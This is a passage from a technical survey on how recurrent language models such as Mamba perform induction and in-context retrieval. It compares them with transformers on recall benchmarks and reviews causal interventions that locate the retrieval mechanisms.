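*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* gives a more detailed account for a simpler model. It has one layer, no decay and a convolution over two tokens. If $x_t$ is the vector for token $t$, the proposed circuit computes

$$y_t=\sum_{\tau\le t}x_\tau\,(x_{\tau-1}^\top x_t).$$

This is the single-layer induction that a convolution makes possible, in which the state stores each token under the one before it.

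The individual weight matrices of a trained model need not resemble this formula, because one matrix can rotate all the vectors and the next can rotate them back without changing the output. The researchers therefore examined products of matrices that such rotations do not affect. One product determines which stored token the layer compares with the current one, and another determines which stored token reaches the output. In a trained model, almost all of the first product's weight connected the current token to stored previous tokens, and the second passed on the token that followed. The weights also contained other patterns, which the researchers attribute to the separation of keys from values.

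The state looked random because the model represents each of its many possible tokens with a fairly short vector. Projecting the state back into the vocabulary revealed the list of key-value pairs.

The circuit also predicts how often recall should succeed. The short vectors overlap, so every stored pair adds some noise to the answer. For $F$ pairs, a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, width $D$ and $N$ state numbers per channel, the probability of a right answer to a single query is approximately

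$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{F+N}}-\sqrt{2\ln V}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The first term measures how far the right answer stands out from the noise. The second estimates the largest noise value among $V$ tokens. With 16 pairs, 1,024 tokens and $N=16$, the formula requires a width of about 73 for 99% accuracy. The best training runs closely followed this curve. The complete nonlinear Mamba also followed it once the researchers roughly halved the effect of $F$, although they chose this adjustment to fit the data.

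This model joins the key and value at the value token, whereas most of the Mamba models with the usual convolution join them at the next key. They differ because a two-token convolution at the next key covers only that key and the value before it, so it cannot reach the original key.

### Associative Treecall

In associative recall, a value always comes right after its key, so a model can pair them by position alone. Aryaman Arora and colleagues therefore designed Associative Treecall, in which a key and its value can be farther apart. A random grammar generates each document as a tree of phrases, and the last token of a phrase is the parent of the others. The model receives a token from the document and must return its parent.

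Suppose the grammar has these three rules, in which capital letters stand for phrases and small letters for tokens:

$$S\to A\;c\;B\;s,\qquad A\to d\;e\;a,\qquad B\to f\;b$$

Expanding $S$ gives the document "d e a c f b s". The parent of "d" is "a", and the parent of "c" is "s", which comes three tokens later. A model that always returned the next token would output "f" for "c". Similarly, in the English phrase "the very old dog", the last word governs the phrase.

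The main version used 20 different tokens and up to five symbols per rule. Each architecture learned the same mechanism it had learned for associative recall. Attention and Based stored information about the key at the value before the lookup, while Mamba retrieved the answer within one layer.

When researchers removed Mamba's convolutions, the model failed at associative recall but still learned Associative Treecall, now using two layers as attention does. The first layer moved information about the key to the value, and the second retrieved it for the query. Without a convolution or attention, the recurrence has to perform the first step. Mamba therefore usually joins keys to values through the convolution, but it can also join them without it.

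It is unclear why this worked on only one of the tasks. Associative Treecall had a vocabulary of 20 tokens instead of 8,192, which may have made the two-layer method easier to learn.

Accuracy on Associative Treecall is also harder to interpret, because the grammar stays the same across training documents and a model can memorise parts of it. A one-layer attention model got 74.7% right, compared with 96.3% for two layers, so most answers did not require two-step induction. In another experiment, the researchers left 20% of the possible query-answer pairs out of training. Two-layer attention was 95.6% accurate on familiar pairs and 68.1% accurate on new ones. The interventions gave largely the same results on both, which suggests that attention and Mamba each handled new pairs the same way as familiar ones, but less successfully. H3 had poor accuracy on familiar pairs but was more accurate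 than Mamba on new ones at three of five widths.

### Three meanings of induction

Whether Mamba performs induction depends partly on what "induction" means. Researchers use the word for a behaviour, the algorithm behind it, and the two attention heads that carry out the algorithm in transformers. *Towards Universality* (2024) distinguishes these three meanings.

Induction, as a behaviour, means predicting B after A B ... A, so one can test for it without looking inside the model. Attention, Based, Mamba and DeltaNet all do it with high accuracy on associative recall. But different methods can produce the same accuracy, as Mamba's change of method on Associative Treecall shows.

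Induction, as an algorithm, has two steps, regardless of which parts of the model perform them. The model first binds B to the A before it, then uses the later A to look up B. In Based and Mamba, the short convolution binds A and B, and a fixed-size state performs the lookup. The interventions support the claim that both models perform induction in this sense. For DeltaNet, they show only that retrieval happens within one layer, because the researchers did not look inside that layer for the binding step.

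In transformers, the induction circuit is a pair of attention heads, a previous-token head and an induction head. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) identifies them with the random-token test of Olsson and colleagues. A head counts as an induction head if it places more than 30% of its attention on the matching position, and as a previous-token head if it places more than 50% on the preceding token. The previous-token head has to select by position rather than content, which may explain why the attention models of Aryaman Arora and colleagues fell from 100% to 5.6% without positional encoding. A convolution distinguishes the previous token from the current one without positional encoding.

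Mamba has no attention heads, so it cannot contain this circuit. Its state updates correspond to an attention-like matrix, but the transformer test could be misleading when applied to it. If Mamba writes the pair "C 3" while reading the next key, F, the later query should draw on the position of F. The transformer test checks for a large weight on 3, so it could miss the mechanism. Mamba without convolutions comes closer to the circuit because its two steps take place in separate layers, but recurrences still perform both steps.

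The circuit definition may be too narrow even for transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that the two kinds of head are enough for induction in a two-layer attention-only model, but that the mechanism is more complex in larger models with more kinds of layer.

The same caution applies to the evidence for the algorithm in Mamba. These models had at most three layers and were trained on one task at a time, so the convolution was needed for little besides recall. In a language model, the convolution also has to support all the model's other predictions, and recall could be spread across many more layers. Even with three layers, Mamba usually retrieved the answer in the first layer but sometimes in the last. Interventions on large pretrained Mamba models suggest partly different locations for the two steps.

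## Tests of large pretrained recurrent language models

The small recurrent models that perform induction were trained almost entirely on recall tasks. To test whether recurrent models trained on ordinary text can also retrieve information from their prompts, many studies have compared their outputs with those of transformers.

### Phone books and copied passages

Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba models with Pythia, a family of transformers, at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both families were trained on the Pile, and the Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity. In the phone-book test, the prompt contains a list of random names and phone numbers, followed by two worked examples, and the model must then give another listed person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model was more accurate than the largest Mamba.

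The smallest Pythia also copied passages of web text more accurately than the largest Mamba. Shuffling the words made copying harder for both families, especially Mamba, whose largest model never reproduced a shuffled passage of 300 tokens. Jelassi and colleagues attribute Mamba's difficulty to its fixed-size state, because shuffled text is harder to compress. But shuffling also removes the grammar and meaning that help a model guess a word it has failed to retrieve, so the drop in accuracy does not show that the state was full.

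The weakness also appeared in a more ordinary task, answering questions about a paragraph. The 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and Pythia did about equally well on short paragraphs, but Mamba's score fell faster as the paragraphs got longer.

### A matched comparison at 8 billion parameters

Waleffe and colleagues made the first controlled comparison at a larger scale. They trained a transformer, a Mamba and a Mamba-2, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens, then trained a new transformer and a new Mamba-2 on 3.5 trillion. The data were 70% English text, 15% text in other languages and 15% code. The table shows accuracy on five standard tests, mainly of common sense and school science, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects where random guessing scores 25%.

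| Test | Transformer, 1.1T tokens | Mamba-2, 1.1T tokens | Transformer, 3.5T tokens | Mamba-2, 3.5T tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five standard tests | 67.9% | 68.6% | 68.1% | 70.6% |
| MMLU, no examples | 38.3% | 28.9% | 45.7% | 47.3% |
| MMLU, five examples | 46.3% | 29.2% | 50.1% | 48.7% |

After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored much lower than the transformer on MMLU in the standard format, where the prompt lists four answers labelled A to D and the model must pick a letter. Waleffe and colleagues also tried a format where the prompt contains only the question, and checked which answer text the model assigned the highest probability. In this format, without examples, Mamba-2 scored 37.7% and the transformer 37.3%. Mamba-2 had the knowledge but could not yet express it as a letter. Waleffe and colleagues suspect that it had trouble passing information from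 each answer to a single letter token. A later section describes interventions that examine the role of single heads in this step.

More training largely removed the problem with letters. Five examples then raised the transformer's score by 4.4 points and Mamba-2's by only about 1.5. Waleffe and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers learn better in context, but the evidence is weak because Mamba-2 started from a higher score and may have had less left to learn about the format. TREC, where a model classifies questions after seeing many examples, provides clearer evidence. Mamba-2 got 54% right and the transformer 68%, although the prompts were on average longer than the 4,096-token sequences used in training.

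On the phone-book test, the transformer was almost perfect on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, while both recurrent models began to make mistakes at about 500. Even after 3.5 trillion tokens of training, Mamba-2 was unreliable on inputs longer than about 1,000 tokens. Its wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places, so its state had kept some information about the entry. Waleffe and colleagues call this "fuzzy memory".

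They also tried giving the name before the phone book, so that the model could ignore every other entry. This improved accuracy, but it still fell well before 4,096 tokens. The next section examines why. The small recurrent models that Jelassi and colleagues trained on a similar lookup task made no errors when the key came first. Waleffe and colleagues expect that fine-tuning on phone books would help their models too.

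In tests that hide a fact (a "needle") in irrelevant text, similar entries seem to be a bigger problem than length. On three versions with a single needle, the Mamba-2 trained on 3.5 trillion tokens scored 100%, 98% and 83%, and the transformer scored 100%, 100% and 75%. On three versions that added other needles as distractors, Mamba-2 scored 40%, 14% and 6%, while the transformer scored 99.5%, 94% and 58%.

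A hybrid with attention in only four of its 56 layers scored 96% on the last of these versions. It also completed the phone-book test perfectly up to 5,500 tokens, which is longer than its training length.

### Retrieving a birth year

The most extensive current evidence comes from 64 training runs in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025). The models had 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens of filtered web text, except a few transformers that trained on 2 trillion. Allen-Zhu compared a Llama-type transformer with Mamba-2 and improved versions of gated linear attention (GLA) and Gated DeltaNet. The three recurrent designs had equally large states and the same division of parameters within each layer, which required some changes to Mamba-2. Allen-Zhu also tested each design with "Canon layers", which are extra short convolutions at several points in every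 layer.

The retrieval test contains five statements of the form "[Name] was born in the year of [Year]", mixed with unrelated Wikipedia text. The model must give the first person's birth year. Guessing among the five years would score 20%. Without the unrelated text, all 24 configurations trained on 1 trillion tokens scored at least 99.1%, so they could handle the question and its answer format.

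With 500 unrelated tokens, every transformer still scored at least 99.5%. The recurrent models' scores fell as low as 72.5% at 1.3 billion parameters and to 94.9–98.2% at 8 billion. With 2,000 unrelated tokens, the best 8-billion-parameter recurrent model scored 68.2%, while both transformers of that size stayed above 97%. With 4,000, the best recurrent score at that size was 50.2%, compared with 94.6% for the transformer with Canon layers.

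Standard benchmarks would not have revealed this gap. The models in the following table all have Canon layers:

| Parameters | Transformer: benchmark average | GLA: benchmark average | Gated DeltaNet: benchmark average | GLA: birth year, 2,000 tokens | Gated DeltaNet: birth year, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 58.9% | 59.7% | 59.4% | 48.3% | 47.9% |
| 3 billion | 63.8% | 64.2% | 64.2% | 71.4% | 54.9% |
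| 8 billion | 67.7% | 68.0% | 68.2% | 66.6% | 68.2% |

Allen-Zhu concludes that recurrent models can learn to retrieve, but much more slowly than transformers. This conclusion is based on the finished models, because the evaluations during training covered standard benchmarks and question answering but not the birth-year test. Scores clearly improve with size at 500 tokens but not at 2,000, where the highest recurrent score, 73.3%, came from one of the two smaller sizes. The smaller recurrent models may have benefited from training on longer sequences, of 16,000 and 12,000 tokens compared with 4,000 for the largest.

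A shortage of memory is a very unlikely explanation. The five years contain only about 30 bits of information, plus whatever is needed to tell the names apart, while the state of an 8-billion-parameter recurrent model holds about 34 million numbers. Allen-Zhu suggests that recurrent models have trouble learning to keep ordinary facts while other text passes through the state. A transformer doesn't have to learn this because it keeps every token.

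The recurrent models were much better at retrieving a single artificial needle, such as a sentence containing a "special magic number". With about 500 tokens of text, all 24 configurations scored at least 99.4%. Such a sentence is more clearly something to remember than a birth year in an encyclopedia, which resembles the text around it. Waleffe and colleagues similarly found that Mamba-2 did well until other needles made the right one less distinctive.

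Transformers without Canon layers scored at most 2.6% when 5,000 unrelated tokens made the prompt longer than their training length. The recurrent models declined more gradually, and the best of them overtook those transformers.

### Why local mixing narrows the gaps between recurrent models

Allen-Zhu's Canon layers are short convolutions over four tokens that add their result to the original vector instead of replacing it. The recurrent models already had one short convolution per layer, and the Canon version added three more.

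Without the extra convolutions, Gated DeltaNet led GLA on the benchmark average by 1.1 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 0.7 at 3 billion and 0.4 at 8 billion. With them, the two models differed by at most 0.3 points and their training losses were nearly the same, though Gated DeltaNet still led by one point on MMLU at 8 billion parameters. GLA gained about twice as much from the convolutions as Gated DeltaNet did, and Mamba-2 gained little except at 3 billion parameters.

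Allen-Zhu's explanation is that the more elaborate update rules mainly helped the models combine neighbouring tokens. A convolution does this directly, so the delta rule has less to add. The benchmark scores alone cannot confirm this account, but Boesch and Wee found that the delta-rule term also mattered much less in small models once a convolution was present. The delta rule also gave no consistent advantage in the birth-year test. Extra local mixing generally improved retrieval in GLA and Gated DeltaNet, but neither matched a transformer.

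*Mamba-3* builds local mixing into the recurrence itself. Leaving out its complex-valued part, the update is

$$h_t=\alpha_th_{t-1}+\beta_tB_{t-1}x_{t-1}+\gamma_tB_tx_t,$$

so each step writes a weighted sum of the current input and the previous one. After training on 100 billion tokens, Mamba-3 did better than Mamba-2 on standard tasks at every size. However, the update adds two finished key–value products. It never multiplies the previous token's key by the current token's value, so unlike a convolution on the keys, it does not by itself store a token under its predecessor.

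Other new recurrent models do better on recall than their predecessors. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) introduces a design with a mixture of linear memories instead of one. At 374 million parameters, its gated versions had the best average of any recurrent model on six recall tasks, but softmax attention still did better. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) reports that a model with 2.9 billion parameters retrieved a hidden pass key perfectly from texts of up to 35,000 tokens. But the surrounding text was one sentence repeated many times, which made the pass key even easier to notice than it would be in ordinary text.

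### Reading the prompt twice

Repeating the prompt is sometimes enough to improve recall. In *Just read twice*, Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) gave models a document and a question, then repeated both before asking for the answer. When the document begins the second time, the state already contains the question, so the model can select what to keep.

They related this to a classic problem in which a program reads two sets, one after the other, and must decide whether they share any elements. A program that reads the input once has to store the first set before it can check the second, so it needs less memory if the smaller set comes first. When they trained small recurrent models to output the shared element, accuracy was higher with the smaller set first. They also proved that a suitable recurrent model that reads the input twice needs memory proportional only to the size of the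 smaller set, whichever comes first. A document followed by a question resembles the harder order, with the larger set first.

Repetition raised the average accuracy of 16 pretrained recurrent models by 11 points on six tasks that involve extracting facts or answering questions from a document. But transformers improved too. The following models have 1.3 billion parameters and trained on the same 50 billion tokens:

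| Model | Prompt once | Prompt twice |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 47.8% | 57.8% |
| Based | 40.3% | 51.8% |
| Mamba | 34.7% | 46.5% |

Mamba, when given its prompt twice, scored within 1.3 points of a transformer given its prompt once. When both were given the prompt twice, the transformer led by 11.3 points, down from 13.1 when both were given it once. Repetition raised Mamba's score but only slightly narrowed the gap between the architectures.

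The transformer's gain from repetition cannot come from easing a memory limit, since the transformer keeps every token. On the first reading, its representations of the document cannot depend on a question that comes later, but on the second reading they can. This effect may also account for part of the gain in recurrent models.

Arora and colleagues also trained a recurrent model that processes the prompt in both directions before answering. At 1.3 billion parameters, it averaged 49.5%, compared with 51.4% for a transformer. The gap was much larger with documents of 2,000 tokens, about twice the length the recurrent model could process in both directions. On one extraction task at that length, the recurrent model scored 55.2% and the transformer 79.7%.

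### Serial recall and position in the prompt

Phone-book and question-answering tasks combine retrieval with other skills. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to pure induction. In each prompt, one token appears several times, each time followed by random tokens, and then appears once more at the end. A model that performs induction should give extra probability to the tokens that followed the earlier occurrences. They averaged the results over thousands of random prompts to remove the effect of any particular token.

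The tests covered seven models: four transformers (7 to 9 billion parameters), Mamba (130 million), Falcon-Mamba (7 billion), and the hybrid RecurrentGemma (9 billion). All seven gave extra probability to the right tokens, though the preference was weak in some transformers and some recurrent models. When a token had occurred three times before, ideal induction would give each of the three tokens that followed it a probability of about one third. Mamba gave each about 1%, and Llama-3.1 (8 billion) about 0.3%. Both are far above chance for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but these probabilities are a poor measure of which architecture retrieves better.

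The effect of position varied between models. Mistral, a transformer, favoured tokens that had followed later occurrences, while Falcon-Mamba favoured those that had followed early occurrences. The effect did not differ consistently between the transformers and the other models.

A second test placed five three-token sequences among random tokens, 200 tokens apart. All five had the same middle token, so a model needed both the first and middle tokens to find the right third one. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba had particular trouble with sequences near the end of the prompt, whereas several of the other models did best there. Bajaj and colleagues summarise the result as a weakness for sequences in the middle, similar to the "lost in the middle" effect known from transformers, but their detailed results support this less clearly for purely recurrent models. Position matters in both kinds of model,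 though the test does not establish a shared weakness in the middle.

Bajaj and colleagues then disabled parts of the models. In the transformers, they removed between 1 and 100 of the heads that most resembled induction heads. In 13 of 16 comparisons, this reduced serial recall more than removing the same number of random heads did. Recurrent layers have no such heads, so they ranked channels by how strongly a small change in each would affect the probability of the right token. Removing the top 5% reduced serial recall by 98% in Mamba and 93% in Falcon-Mamba, compared with 6% and 11% for random channels.

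Removing 1% of the channels gave inconsistent results. Random removal did more damage than targeted removal in Falcon-Mamba and nearly doubled the recall signal in Mamba. The ranking also selects channels for their effect on the right answer, so removing them should reduce the recall signal regardless of how they produce that effect. The experiment shows that the recall signal depends heavily on a small share of the channels, but it does not show that these channels match tokens as induction heads do.

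### Knowledge, retrieval and answer format

A low score on a question about a document can mean that the model did not retrieve the answer, misunderstood the question or could not give the answer in the expected form. A correct answer can come from knowledge in the weights rather than the document. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) distinguished between some of these possibilities. They trained a softmax transformer and four recurrent models, each with about 340 million parameters, on 15 billion tokens of web text.

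One test replaced the answer in a document with a different one, so that a model could not succeed by relying on its existing knowledge. When asked the original question from the TriviaQA dataset, the transformer gave the new answer 16.4% of the time and Kimi Delta Attention, a recurrent model with a gated delta rule, did so 14.4% of the time. When the prompt instead ended with the four words that came just before the answer in the document, the transformer scored 73.8% and the recurrent model 60.3%. The original question had hidden most of this difference in retrieval because both models mostly failed to use the document when answering it.

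Ordinary text showed the same dependence on the cue. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured loss on the second occurrence of rare tokens that had first appeared at least 512 tokens earlier. The recurrent models' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher than the transformer's when the same token preceded both occurrences, but only 0.02 to 0.20 nats higher when the preceding tokens differed. The recurrent models were thus weakest at induction over long distances, rather than at using earlier text in general.

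The weakness came at least partly from training. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single DeltaNet layer only on recall, with the same state size as one layer of their language models. It retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a context of about 16,000 tokens. They then changed the last fifth of language-model training by repeating some sentences within the context and giving more weight to tokens that are easier to predict with a longer context. With the architecture and number of training tokens unchanged, the two changes together closed the gap to a normally trained transformer in long-distance recall, but made general language modelling slightly worse.

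Allen-Zhu points out that accuracy alone does not show whether a model failed to store a fact or failed to read it back. This limit applies even to tests that isolate retrieval. For example, a model that gets most digits of a phone number right may have stored the number weakly in its state, or it may have stored the number accurately but mixed it with similar entries when looking it up.

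## Interventions inside large pretrained recurrent models

Causal interventions inside a model can help show whether it failed to store information or failed to look it up. Researchers have applied them to pretrained recurrent models of up to 8 billion parameters to find out which parts retrieve information, why those parts fail, and whether examples in a prompt have the same internal effects as they do in a transformer.

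### Gather and aggregate heads in a transformer

MMLU tests retrieval as well as knowledge, because the model has to answer with the letter of an option in the prompt. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) uses it to find where retrieval happens in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1, a transformer; Falcon-Mamba, which uses the original Mamba layer; and Llamba, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama-3.1.

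They removed layers one at a time from the end of each model. Scores on six tests of general knowledge and common sense fell steadily. The MMLU score hardly changed until they removed one particular layer, and then it collapsed. For Llama, they kept the first 18 of its 32 layers, ending with that one, and switched off all but one attention head in each of the last two of those layers. The shortened model still got 66.3% on MMLU. Switching off either of those two remaining heads reduced this to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four answer choices.

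The attention patterns of these heads suggest how they work together. An option such as "A. WPA" might consist of the tokens "A", ".", "W", "PA" and a line break. At the line break, the gather head attends to the other tokens of the option and condenses them into one vector. At the end of the prompt, the aggregate head in the next layer attends to the line breaks after the four options. It puts the most weight on the one after the correct option and so retrieves that option's letter. In 2023, Lieberum and others had described both kinds of head in Chinchilla, a transformer with 70 billion parameters, but only for multiple-choice questions.

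This procedure resembles induction. The gather head binds the letter to the text of the option, as a previous-token head binds a token to its predecessor, and the aggregate head performs the lookup. Unlike a previous-token head, a gather head condenses a whole segment of text.

The shortened Llama scored only 39% on the six knowledge tests, compared with about 69% for the full model, and Bick and colleagues also conclude from this that MMLU requires little knowledge. This does not follow, because a model needs some knowledge of which option is right to choose the correct letter two thirds of the time. The knowledge tests compare the probabilities of complete written answers, and the missing layers may matter more for that. Guessing would score about 33% on these tests, so the shortened model's score also had little room to fall when the two heads were off.

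A test on the complete Llama is more convincing. Removing the 30 heads that mattered most for looking up values in a dictionary lowered its MMLU score from 68.1% to 38.7% but its knowledge score only from 68.5% to 64.4%.

It is less clear that the same two heads are central to retrieval in general. With a dictionary of 20 words and numbers, the complete Llama found the right number 85.6% of the time. Its accuracy was still 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head, so other heads can do part of the retrieval. Bick and colleagues also ranked Llama's heads by removing them one at a time on dictionaries of the same size, and neither head was among the 50 most important. They report that small changes in the test, such as a space at the end of the prompt, strongly affect how much individual heads seem to matter.

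### The same two stages in recurrent models

Recurrent layers have no attention heads, but their updates correspond to attention-like matrices, one per head in Mamba-2 and one per channel in the original Mamba. Bick and colleagues treated each of these as a head and repeated the experiment. They kept one gather head and two aggregate heads in the shortened Llamba, and four channels for each stage in the shortened Falcon-Mamba. The MMLU scores were:

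| Heads kept in the last two layers | Llama-3.1 | Llamba | Falcon-Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate | 66.3% | 58.9% | 52.3% |
| Aggregate only | 24.4% | 42.2% | 35.9% |
| Gather only | 25.6% | 38.0% | 39.4% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 29.8% | 25.0% |

Both stages matter in all three models. In Bick and colleagues' results, removing either stage brought accuracy close to chance only in Llama, though they state the finding more generally. The recurrent models kept a good part of their ability with one stage missing, possibly because earlier layers, which remained intact, did some of the gathering or aggregating.

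A further test restricted the remaining gather heads to tokens within the same option and the remaining aggregate heads to the final token of each option. Bick and colleagues report that accuracy stayed the same in all three models. This supports their account of the route the information takes, which the attention patterns alone could not establish.

Falcon-Mamba provides stronger evidence than Llamba that recurrent models develop the gather-and-aggregate mechanism independently. Llamba was trained to imitate Llama, and its gather and aggregate heads are in the same layers as Llama's, so it may have copied the arrangement. Falcon-Mamba had no such teacher, and its gather and aggregate stages are in layers 35 and 36 of 64.

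The mechanism is less precise in the recurrent models. Llama's heads put most of their weight on a few tokens. In Llamba and Falcon-Mamba, gather heads also pick up tokens from neighbouring options, and aggregate heads put weight on both the line breaks and the tokens around them. This mixes irrelevant information into the summary of the right option. Bick and colleagues attribute this wider spread of weight to the fixed-size state, but the lack of a softmax may also contribute.

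They argue that recurrent models compensate by using more heads. Llama needed one aggregate head to reach 98% of its full MMLU score, while Llamba needed two heads to reach 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four channels to reach 86%. But a Falcon-Mamba channel carries one number per token, while a Llama head carries 128, so by that measure Falcon-Mamba's aggregation is concentrated in a smaller part of the model than Llama's.

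Removing heads from the complete models gave mixed evidence of redundancy. Losing its 30 most important retrieval heads lowered Llamba's MMLU score only from 60.7% to 58.1%, a much smaller drop than Llama's. But a 3-billion-parameter Llamba fell from 52.5% to 42.6% after losing just ten heads, a larger drop than in a Llama of similar size. On a test of extracting facts from web pages, the larger Llamba scored 20% before any removal and Llama 91%, so Llamba's small loss there partly reflects its low starting score.

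### One layer or two

Aryaman Arora and colleagues had concluded from small models that transformers bind keys to values while Mamba retrieves directly. Bick and colleagues disagree, having found the same two stages in both architectures. They attribute the difference to the models and tasks, since the earlier study trained models with at most three layers on artificial tasks, whereas theirs examined pretrained models on ordinary benchmarks.

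The disagreement has since narrowed because the revised small-model study found that Mamba's convolution binds keys to values in the same layer that does the lookup. The two groups still disagree about whether binding and lookup happen in one layer or two.

Pretraining does not seem to decide this. *Towards Universality* traced induction in a pretrained Mamba with 130 million parameters and found both steps in one layer. The prompts were random tokens that contained A B and then, 8 to 128 tokens later, A again. Just before the second A, the researchers replaced one layer's state with its state from a prompt that had a different token in place of B. In layer 17 of 24, this lowered the model's score for B by 8 to 10 units on a logarithmic scale. A drop of 8 makes B about 3,000 times less likely relative to a token whose score does not change. The next most consistent effect, in layer 20, was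 a drop of at most 2.

They then traced where layer 17 gets this information. Only the convolution's output at the token after B mattered, and it depended on both A and B. The convolution therefore joins A and B one token late and writes the pair to the state, from which the model can retrieve B when A appears again. Most of the small Mamba models had the same delay.

The difference more likely comes from the length of the text that the model has to bind. In induction, A and B are neighbours and fit into Mamba's four-token convolution. With the option "A. WPA", a convolution that ends at the line break covers ".", "W", "PA" and the line break but misses the letter. A recurrence can reach farther back, so one layer can gather the option and a later one can perform the lookup. The small models support this explanation, because Mamba also used two layers for Associative Treecall when it had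 no convolution for the binding.

The one-token delay also appears in a task with names. A model reads text such as "Ann, Bob and Cy went to the shop. Cy and Ann gave a book to" and should continue with "Bob". Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, found that a pretrained Mamba with 370 million parameters depends heavily on layer 39 of 48 for this task. The convolution there moves each name one token forward before the layer writes it to its state. At that later position, the researchers subtracted the average activation for one name and added the average for another. This changed the model's answer to the intended name more than 95% of the time. Neither study could explain what the delay is for.

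### Retrieval with the name first

Waleffe and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 made many mistakes when looking up numbers in a phone book, even when the prompt gave the name before the phone book. Yarden and colleagues studied why, using that model and Codestral-Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 trained mainly for code.

The prompts gave a name twice, listed a phone book of up to 200 entries for Waleffe and colleagues' model or 500 for Codestral-Mamba, and then asked for the number, repeating the name. A second version placed the word "target" directly before the right entry, which added at most two tokens. On long phone books, this word more than doubled the accuracy of Waleffe and colleagues' model and also improved Codestral-Mamba's. Accuracy still fell as the phone book got longer, but much more slowly.

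The marker word marks an entry as important as the model reads it. Without the marker, the model has to infer this from a name it read hundreds of tokens earlier. The prompts are otherwise identical, so Yarden and colleagues could look for the internal difference behind the gain.

They first examined the recurrent state. They replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained a linear classifier, or probe, for each layer to read the right profession from the state after the entry. The probes succeeded more often, and at earlier layers, when the prompt contained the marker word. Without the marker word, the model seems to store the right entry poorly, rather than storing it well and failing to read it. But probes give only correlational evidence, and a linear probe can miss information that the state holds in a nonlinear form.

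### Changing the gates of ten tokens

Yarden and colleagues found that, with the marker word, the selection gates distinguished the digits of the right number from other digits more clearly and at earlier layers. To test whether this difference affects the answer, they ran both versions of each prompt and copied gate values from one run to the other, but only at the ten digits of the right number.

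Copying the gates from the marked prompt into the unmarked one raised accuracy almost to the level of the marked prompt. Copying them in the other direction lowered accuracy to the level of the unmarked prompt. Therefore, these gates account for most of the benefit of the marker word.

The researchers also multiplied the gates at those ten digits by a constant, without using values from another prompt. A large enough constant made the model almost perfectly accurate, and a constant well below 1 brought accuracy close to zero. Users could not apply this directly as a remedy, because they would need to know which entry is right. Although the intervention covered only ten tokens, it changed 71,680 gate values, because the 8-billion-parameter model has 56 layers with 128 heads each.

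Multiplying the gates gives weaker evidence about the original cause than exchanging them, because writing a number much more strongly could compensate for almost any later loss, even one unrelated to the gates. The exchange used only values that the model had produced on a nearly identical prompt.

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also improved recurrent models with a less targeted intervention in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. In a layer that seemed to restrict the flow of information, they multiplied activations that vary strongly with the selection gate by two or five. Scores rose by 8.27% on average across seven models and six benchmarks, without task-specific tuning. But in the 130-million-parameter Mamba, the procedure selected 668 of 768 candidates and so amplified most of the layer, which makes the result hard to attribute to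 a narrow bottleneck or to the gates themselves.

### Why relevance reaches the gates too late

A gate is computed only from its own token's vector, so the gate at a digit can respond to the queried name only after earlier layers have written something like "this digit belongs to the right entry" into that vector. The model must first match the entry's name to the queried name, then pass the result to the digits. The last digit is more than ten tokens after the name, too far for one convolution to reach. With the marker word, the model can skip the comparison.

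Yarden and colleagues measured this delay with probes that had to distinguish the last digit of the right number from the last digits of other numbers. With the marker word, the probes could do this from the digit's vector after one or two layers. Without it, they needed nearly ten layers to reach their best performance. The gates began to reflect relevance at about the same layer as the vectors, but took roughly ten more layers to reflect it fully.

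To find out which layers mattered, the researchers copied the marked prompt's gates into the unmarked run in the first layer only, then in the first two, and so on. Each added layer within a range of early and middle layers raised accuracy a little. In the first layers of this range, the digit's vector already encoded its relevance, but the digit's gates did not yet respond properly. The model was therefore updating its state in important layers before the gates there could favour the right entry.

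Copying the digits' whole vectors instead of the gates produced almost the same pattern. A layer computes its keys and queries from these vectors, as well as its gates, so if the keys or queries had also contained errors, copying the vectors would have worked better than copying the gates alone. This supports the view that the gates are the main problem in those layers.

### What this adds to the capacity explanation

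When the name comes first, the model has to keep only the name and one number, so a lack of room in its state cannot explain the failures. Yarden and colleagues identify a cause that would remain even with a larger state.

Their result does not replace the capacity explanation for the usual order, in which the phone book comes first. In that order, nothing marks an entry as relevant while the model reads it, so even perfect gates could not favour the right one. Capacity and interference may both limit the model here.

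When Yarden and colleagues multiplied the gates to strengthen only the right number, leaving the gates of all other entries unchanged, the model could still retrieve the number after reading the rest of the phone book. Later entries therefore need not erase a number or drown it out if the model writes it strongly enough.

The attention-like matrices that Bick and colleagues inspected reflect both writing to the state and reading from it, because a token's weight depends on its gate as well as on how well its key matches the query. A blurred pattern in an aggregate head could therefore begin with gates that wrote relevant and irrelevant tokens about equally strongly. If so, the apparent reading problem in Bick and colleagues' study would begin with a writing problem like the one Yarden and colleagues describe. Neither study tested this, and they used different tasks.

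Yarden and colleagues suggest that both training and architecture may be responsible. Ordinary text may provide too little training signal for carrying information about relevance over long distances, and a gate whose input is a single token's vector gets this information only after many layers. The small recurrent models of Jelassi and colleagues learned to select in a simpler lookup task, which suggests that training is part of the problem.

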